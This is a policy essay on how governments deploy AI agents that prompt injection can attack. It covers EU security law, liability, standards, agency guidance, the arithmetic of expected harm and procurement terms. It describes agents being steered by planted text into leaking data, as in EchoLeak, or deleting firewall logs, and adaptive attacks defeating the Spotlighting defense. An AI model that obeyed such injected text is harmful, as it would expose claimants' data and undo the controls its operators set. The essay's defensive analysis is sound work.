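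Security law often relies on a cycle in which someone finds a flaw, the manufacturer fixes it and customers install the fix. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, a manufacturer must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available (Mondaq, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

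That works for EchoLeak, which had a vulnerability number and a fix. It works less well for the underlying weakness, because no patch can stop a model from ever obeying text in an email. A manufacturer that reported every successful injection as a separate vulnerability might have to keep reporting indefinitely. If it reported the general weakness once instead, each later fix would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

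Still, this does more to explain why the rules fit AI awkwardly than why they lag deployment. The Cyber Resilience Act accepts mitigation as well as correction, so blocking a route through which data could be stolen would count. The AI standards also allow for the problem. ETSI requires updates only "where possible" and contingency plans for cases in which no update is available, and it warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls an organisation applies. A quality management standard avoids the problem by certifying a company's procedures rather than the absence of flaws. NIST's proof about the limits of safeguards came with advice to red team constantly, which would suit a certificate that expires after a few months better than one issued once.

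### Others pay for part of the damage

When an agent sends a case file to a stranger, much of the harm falls on the person in the file. The office and the model's supplier may therefore spend too little on security, even if both act sensibly by their own accounts. Suppose a safeguard costs c a year and reduces the expected damage by ΔL, and the office bears a share s of that damage. The safeguard is worth buying for society if c < ΔL, but for the office only if

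c < s · ΔL

Suppose the safeguard costs £50,000 and prevents £200,000 of expected damage, but the office bears only 10% of that damage. The office would save £20,000, which is less than the safeguard's price, so it will not buy it. Under ETSI's standard, organisations choose their controls partly by cost and by their "corporate risk tolerance". This is normal in security management, but it does not account for how much risk the claimants would accept.

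Liability law is still changing. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reports that on 8 October 2026 the Law Commission of England and Wales proposed treating software and AI systems as products however a company supplies them, which suggests that the present law leaves this in doubt. The proposal would also let courts presume a defect when evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. This could matter a great deal after a prompt injection, because a victim can rarely reconstruct what the model did.

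Some incentives to improve security do exist. OpenAI spent heavily on GPT-Red without any standard that required it. Customers evidently care enough about prompt injection for developers to publish and compare their results. The state lost the money in the Californian unemployment fraud, so it had a direct reason to want better checks. Penalties are also growing. Breaches of the Cyber Resilience Act can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Italy has had criminal penalties since 30 September 2026 for failing to adopt required safeguards or human oversight in high-risk AI, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

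The lack of a pass mark best explains the state of the technical standards, and the pace of new models makes it harder to settle on one. Incomplete liability helps explain why buyers and suppliers did not fill the gap themselves. The evidence for this last point is the weakest, because it rests mainly on reasoning about incentives, not on measurements of what organisations would spend if they had to pay for all the damage.

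### Should binding rules come early?

The case against early rules is that they may lock in weak tests. In 2024, a committee might reasonably have required that attacks in AgentDojo, then a new benchmark, succeed less than 2% of the time. The Spotlighting defense could have met that requirement, but Nasr and colleagues later showed that an adaptive attacker defeats it almost every time. Suppliers would have had a legal reason to tune their products to the old test, and regulators would have had to presume that the products were secure.

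Rushing the standards makes this more likely. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets standards for the AI Act skip the formal vote if the consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation are then held over for the next version. If that happens with the cybersecurity standard, a weak test that a reviewer spots in 2026 may still become the recognised route to compliance. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. An outside complainant has also taken a case to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's handling of AI standardisation, after asking about transparency rules and the range of experts on the committee.

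Supporters of binding requirements argue that nobody measures attack rates unless required to. Public bodies still lack the rates they need to judge their own risk, and voluntary documents have not changed this. Waiting for a perfect test could also mean waiting indefinitely, because attackers will keep adapting to whatever test a committee considers.

Voluntary standards can become the basis for law. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) describes how Australia made security rules for smart devices mandatory in March 2026, based on an ETSI standard from 2020. This precedent is less encouraging for AI because compliance is harder to check. An inspector can confirm in minutes that smart devices meet a basic requirement, such as not all sharing one default password, but testing whether an agent withstands adversarial attacks takes longer.

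Both sides have a point, but their arguments concern different kinds of rules. Rules that set a pass mark risk locking in a weak test. That risk is much smaller if the rules instead require suppliers to test their systems and publish the best attack success rate that an independent, adaptive attacker achieved, along with the attacker's budget, knowledge and number of attempts. Buyers could then see a bad test method, and using one would not earn the supplier a presumption of security.

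Incident-reporting requirements also carry little of that danger. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, and they may produce the first systematic record of exploited flaws in AI products sold in Europe, if manufacturers treat a successful prompt injection as a flaw. In the United States, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill that same month to create a federal board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. The board would have no power to regulate, but it could establish how an attack worked and what damage it did.

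## How are governments deploying systems that can be attacked, and on what conditions?

Governments are deploying AI systems before standards are settled. Many officials already use language models every day, and some departments run agents. Deployment policies vary, with some strictly limiting access and others ordering the removal of obstacles to deployment.

### How far adoption has gone

US states mostly use generative AI for office work. NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers (CIOs), surveyed 51 state and territory CIOs in the summer of 2025 for *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025). Of these CIOs, 82% said employees in their own organisations used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. NASCIO's *Beyond Generation* (2026) repeats the figure as if 82% of employees used the tools, but it is a share of CIOs.

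Agents are much rarer. *Beyond Generation* counts eight states with some agentic tools in production. Nearly every state has piloted AI, according to Code for America (2026), but only a small group uses it at large scale across several agencies. In other states, AI often handles narrow jobs such as fraud detection or document processing.

The US federal government's public inventory of its AI use cases leaves out the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the total rose 105%, from 1,757 in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a smaller increase, presumably because it starts from a later count for 2024. Some of the growth is only better reporting. NASA went from 18 use cases to 425 mainly because the reporting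 requirements changed. About half of the 3,611 use cases had reached a pilot or full use. Oliverio's *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026) describes the Department of Veterans Affairs' 367 entries, which range from clinical tools used during patient care to systems that help process benefits.

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, opened an AI platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that by the end of August 2026 the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, and that the department was adding ChatGPT and Grok to Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reported in April that staff had built 100,000 agents. By late June, the department's AI office, CDAO (2026), counted hundreds of thousands. Yet officials listed only 378 defence use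 cases in February, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The cases GAO examined included automatic target recognition.

The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) found that 37% of 87 UK public bodies had deployed AI by autumn 2023. That figure is probably far out of date.

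None of these counts shows how many systems read material from outsiders or can act on it, which is what matters to an attacker. The federal inventory classes about 12% of uses as "high-impact". Agencies had to bring these up to minimum risk-management standards in April 2026 or stop them. But a use counts as high-impact only if AI is the principal basis for a decision or action. Agencies exempted 110 uses otherwise presumed to be high-impact, many of them because AI was not the principal basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all.

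Even her version would miss some security risks, since the Microsoft assistant in the EchoLeak demonstration could leak data without deciding anything.

### What six security agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, announced guidance written jointly with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the six agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups:

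- privilege risks, where an agent has more rights than its task needs and whoever manipulates it can use them
- design and configuration risks, for example when software checks an agent's rights once at start-up and relies on that answer afterwards
- behaviour risks, where an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker steers it
- structural risks, where an error or a planted instruction passes from one agent or tool to the next
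- accountability risks, where the records are too long or scattered to show which step caused an action.

In one of their examples, an agent that installs security updates can write to any file. A malicious employee without administrator rights gets the agent to delete the firewall logs, another case of a confused deputy.

The agencies recommend starting with well-defined, low-risk tasks and adding access and autonomy in steps, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce them. They say organisations should rate each kind of action by its impact, its likelihood and whether it can be reversed. People should approve high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is needed at all, since eliminating it may be safer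 than automating it.

Their strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, this rules out the benefits agent described earlier, because case files are sensitive even if the agent opens only one at a time. But much of the document covers how to control high-impact actions, which would hardly be necessary if everyone followed the strict rule. The agencies also observe that agents increasingly support critical infrastructure and defence. One of them, the National Security Agency, is part of the department whose staff built hundreds of thousands of agents in six months.

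### Whether a person must always be involved

US officials also disagree about human oversight. At a conference on 21 October 2026, covered by MeriTalk, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cuts and limited contract support. He would let tools do the work and report back, but they would have restricted rights and be monitored constantly.

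A rough calculation supports Rojas. If an agent takes 20 actions per claim and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, each claim takes ten minutes to check. An office that handles 1,000 claims a day would need about 21 people checking full-time. The experiment in which most testers approved a dangerous command suggests that many of those checks would fail to catch dangerous actions.

The two officials may disagree less than they seem to. Phogat was talking about oversight as AI pursues assigned goals, which need not mean approving every step, and Rojas wanted agents to have fewer rights than the employees who use them. An office could follow both by having people decide the few actions it cannot reverse and using software to enforce limits on the rest. But a false report of a claimant's rent looks like one of the harmless steps that would be left to software.

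Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement is putting more than 50 government entities under new central controls, according to Khaleej Times' *AI agents could be tricked into accessing sensitive UAE government data* (2026). Najyb Al Maskari, who runs the department's cybersecurity operations, lists auditing, monitoring, guardrails and the ability to shut a model down. His main worry is an attacker who makes an agent carry out an action that appears authorised, and he warns that organisations often build agents and then leave them to run. A central team can spot the same malicious text arriving at several offices, but a mistake in the shared controls exposes all of them.

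### Withhold, deploy in stages or deploy widely

Some specialists would keep machine learning systems out of critical decisions until someone can show that they are robust. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a July 2022 workshop that included people from industry, universities, law and government. Most participants had serious reservations about using AI in at least some high-risk settings, though they did not propose a general rule for which ones. The six security agencies now take a similar position on agents and sensitive tasks, at least until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

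The best argument against deploying a vulnerable model is that it is hard to withdraw later. Musser and colleagues note that fixing a model's weakness may require expensive retraining or be impossible, and that removing one component from a complex system can have effects that are hard to predict. They therefore expect organisations to keep using some models with known weaknesses. An agency that probably won't remove a vulnerable model later should be more reluctant to install it now.

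Waiting until a system is shown to be robust may mean never deploying it, because there is no agreed measure of robustness. People who wait also keep whatever they use now, which has its own drawbacks.

NASCIO and the officials in Abu Dhabi and Washington prefer to introduce AI step by step within strict limits, as do the six agencies for low-risk tasks. NASCIO describes five phases in which AI first drafts text for people, then keeps track of context, then takes limited actions such as pre-filling a form, then manages work across several systems, and finally starts work without a request. NASCIO would treat agents as untrusted by default in every phase, and expects states to try them internally before using them for citizens. A gradual approach limits the harm from early mistakes and lets staff learn how the system fails while the stakes are low.

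An early phase without incidents is weak evidence that an agent will be safe with more rights. Attackers gain little from an agent that pre-fills forms. Once the same agent can approve payments, they have more to gain, so attempts are likely to increase just as each success becomes more harmful. A public body that widens an agent's rights after six months without an incident has learned about ordinary errors but hardly anything about attackers. It would do better to have someone attack a copy of the agent with the new rights before granting them to the real one.

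US defence leaders want to deploy AI widely and fast. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes a memo in which Pete Hegseth, the head of the defence department, tells commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech published by Air University, he said the department now treats barriers in testing, contracting and security approval as operational risks. According to Annett and Giordano, Emil Michael, his under secretary for research, argues that the department has historically used too little AI.

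Civilian agencies offer better evidence that delay does harm. FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026) reports that an automated system helped Veterans Affairs cut the average time to process a claim from 141 days to 81. The agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, receives four to five million claims a day and has about 500 fraud investigators, or 8,000 to 10,000 claims per investigator per day. Investigators could not read them all, so the realistic alternative to the agency's 250 models is simpler software or no check at all. A clinic that fools one of these models mostly gets what it would have got without the model. The same argument applies to any system that adds a check, provided staff keep looking for fraud in other ways, but not to a system that replaces a check or gives attackers a new way in, as an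 agent with access to files and email does.

Participants in the workshop agreed that the many flaws in ordinary software should not distract from dealing with those in AI. Military systems must also withstand foreign armies, which have more money, time and motive to attack than almost any criminal. Fielding a target-recognition system quickly is of little use if the opponent has prepared an attack on it. One criticism published in Inkstick is that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability or performance. The GAO report found that the office responsible for AI had not defined roles for its forum on responsible use and lacked staff for that work.

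### What a small success rate adds up to

The choice between these positions depends partly on numbers. OpenAI's lowest published rate for its attacker's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.05% per attempt, while other testers found about 3% for indirect injections. If attempts are independent, n attempts at a success rate of p give the following results, where the expected number of successes is n · p:

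| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 0.05% | Expected successes at 0.05% | Chance of at least one success at 3% | Expected successes at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 26.3% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 4.9% | 0.05 | 95.2% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 39.4% | 0.5 | Over 99.9% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 99.3% | 5 | Over 99.9% | 300 |

A model that resists 1,999 out of 2,000 attacks will almost certainly fail at least once in 10,000 attempts, and about five attacks should be expected to succeed. Whether to use the model depends on what those five attacks would do.

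Let h be the harm from a success that nobody corrects, c the cost of undoing one, and q the share of successes that the office notices in time to undo. The expected harm is then

n · p · [q · c + (1 − q) · h]

Suppose each successful attack sends a payment of £5,000 to the wrong person, the office catches 80% of these payments before the money leaves, and cancelling one takes £200 of staff time. The average harm per success is 0.8 × £200 + 0.2 × £5,000, or £1,160, so five successes cost £5,800. If the office couldn't cancel any payments, they would cost £25,000. Now suppose a successful attack sends a claimant's medical history to a stranger. The office can't undo that disclosure however quickly it notices, so q is zero.

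Attempts are rarely independent, so successes cluster, though the expected number stays the same if p is the true average. Suppose a government runs the same model in hundreds of offices, and an attacker has a one in 20 chance of finding a text that works in 100 of them and otherwise succeeds in none. The expected number of successes is still five, but if the attack works, 100 offices fail together and may all need the same few experts. A government should worry about this more than a single office does, and might use different models for services that back each other up.

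### A summariser, a benefits decision and a grid controller

The table below compares three systems. One summarises public consultation responses for staff who can open the originals, and has no tools. Another decides benefit claims, and the third sends commands to an electricity grid. All the numbers are invented, and the attack rate for a grid controller might be unrelated to the rate for a language model. Harm is the average per successful attack, after any recovery. The second-to-last column shows the highest success rate that would keep expected harm below £100,000 a year. The last column shows how many attempts testers would need to make, all of them failing, to be 95% confident that a given attack method stays below that rate.

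| System | Attempts a year | Harm per success | Tolerable success rate | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document summariser | 10,000 | £50 | 20% | 14 |
| Benefits decision | 1,000 | £5,000 | 2% | 149 |
| Grid controller | 10 | £500 million | 0.002% | About 150,000 |

Almost any current model would be good enough for the summariser, even though it faces the most attacks, because a misleading summary wastes some staff time and anyone who doubts it can read the original response. The figures would change completely if the office let the summariser read case files and load images from outside addresses.

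The benefits decision is the hardest to settle. It depends on whose test of the model the office believes, because a rate of 0.05% would be well within the limit and a rate of 3% would exceed it. At 3%, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.03 × £5,000, or £150,000 a year.

But the £100,000 limit was arbitrary, and a faster service has value too. Suppose the office decides 20,000 claims a year, the system saves 60 days on each, as at Veterans Affairs, and each day of waiting costs a claimant £1. The benefit is £1.2 million, eight times the expected loss. If fraudsters share a method that works and attempts rise from 1,000 to 10,000, the expected loss rises to £1.5 million, which is more than the benefit. Both estimates are shaky. FedTech says only that the automated system helped to shorten the wait, so the software itself may have saved fewer than 60 days.

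Ordinary errors may also matter more than attacks. Veterans Affairs reported that it handled 94% of individual issues correctly, but only 83% of whole claims. At the 83% rate, an office would make mistakes in 3,400 of 20,000 claims, compared with 30 successful attacks out of 1,000. Each successful attack is worse than an ordinary error, because a fraudster chooses the claim that pays most and there is no wronged claimant to appeal. But an office that spent its whole budget on resisting injections and none on reducing ordinary errors would serve its claimants badly.

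For the grid controller, even 150,000 failed attempts would not rule out that an untried method could work, so a model should not have direct, unlimited control of a grid. The operator can reduce the harm from an attack instead of improving the model. If separate protective equipment that the model cannot override kept the damage from any bad command to £500,000, the tolerable success rate for attacks would rise from 0.002% to 2%. Making the model a thousand times harder to fool would have the same effect, but engineers know far better how to limit the damage. The operator could also let the model forecast demand while people or fixed rules issue the commands.

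### What a public buyer can demand

The idea that governments should make security a condition of using AI predates AI agents. Marcus Comiter's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Harvard Belfer Center, 2019) proposed "AI security compliance" programmes modelled partly on the payment card industry's security rules. Users would assess how suitable AI was for a task before adopting it, make attacks harder, and plan their response to a successful one. Regulators would enforce compliance for government and other important uses. Musser and colleagues added in 2023 that governments should go beyond writing standards and provide test beds or make audits possible.

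While the legal duties remain incomplete, a public body can put much of this into a contract. In NASCIO's survey, only 41% of state CIOs had procurement terms for generative AI in place in 2025. The calculation above suggests that such terms should help a buyer know how often attacks succeed, limit the harm, and notice when either changes.

A contract should begin with a threat model. For the benefits office, it might describe someone who can upload any number of letters, knows which model the agent uses and can practise on that model through an ordinary paid account. The contract should also define failure. Musser and colleagues give the example of sunglasses, which can defeat face recognition even though wearing them wouldn't normally be called an attack. Unless the contract covers such cases, the supplier and the buyer may later dispute whether the product failed.

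The buyer then needs outsiders to attack the complete system under that threat model and adapt their attacks to its defences. The six security agencies recommend red teaming and regular third-party reviews. The buyer should choose the testers and receive their full results. Many agencies could not judge a supplier's own tests. *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report* (Collins, 2026) says that officials lack access to technical experts who can evaluate proposals and the performance of AI systems. Small offices that buy the same product could share the cost of one test, though each would still have to test its own connections to files and email.

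An update can make test results out of date, so the supplier should give notice before it changes the model, the filters or the developer's instructions, and let the buyer keep the old version long enough to repeat the test. The security agencies also advise keeping earlier versions so that an organisation can return to one that behaved well. Urgent security fixes need an exception, because attackers could use the flaw during the notice period.

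Incident reporting supplies the number of real attempts, which is missing from every calculation here. A supplier sees attacks on all its customers and should tell each of them about methods that could work on their systems, including attempts that failed. It should also keep the records investigators need and hand them over. Buyers must also share what they learn. According to Collins, the GAO found that agencies do not systematically collect or share lessons from past AI purchases.

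The office also needs a way to work without the model. If it normally decides 1,000 claims a day and its remaining staff can manage 300, switching the system off for ten working days leaves 7,000 claims undecided. Managers who know this will hesitate to switch it off, even during an attack. To maintain a fallback, the office must keep paying enough trained staff and give them time to practise. This is hard to reconcile with the staff cuts that make automation attractive, and an agency that counts the salaries of these staff as savings has probably overestimated the benefit.

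Finally, the buyer needs the right to switch the system off at once, without the supplier's consent or a financial penalty. NASCIO, the officials in Abu Dhabi and the industry speakers at the October conference all ask for some way to stop an agent. The contract has to specify who may exercise this right, and switching off has to include revoking the agent's credentials. Stopping an agent does not undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email, so this right is most useful for systems whose actions the office can still reverse.

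Large buyers can get such terms more easily than small ones. A supplier that sells one chatbot to millions of customers has little reason to negotiate with a single benefits office, but it may negotiate with a national government or a group of states buying together. Such terms are also harder to get when a company offers an AI product before the agency has defined a need, as in purchases that Collins describes. An agency that buys this way has no threat model to put in the contract, and it has less power to ask for one once its staff depend on the product.
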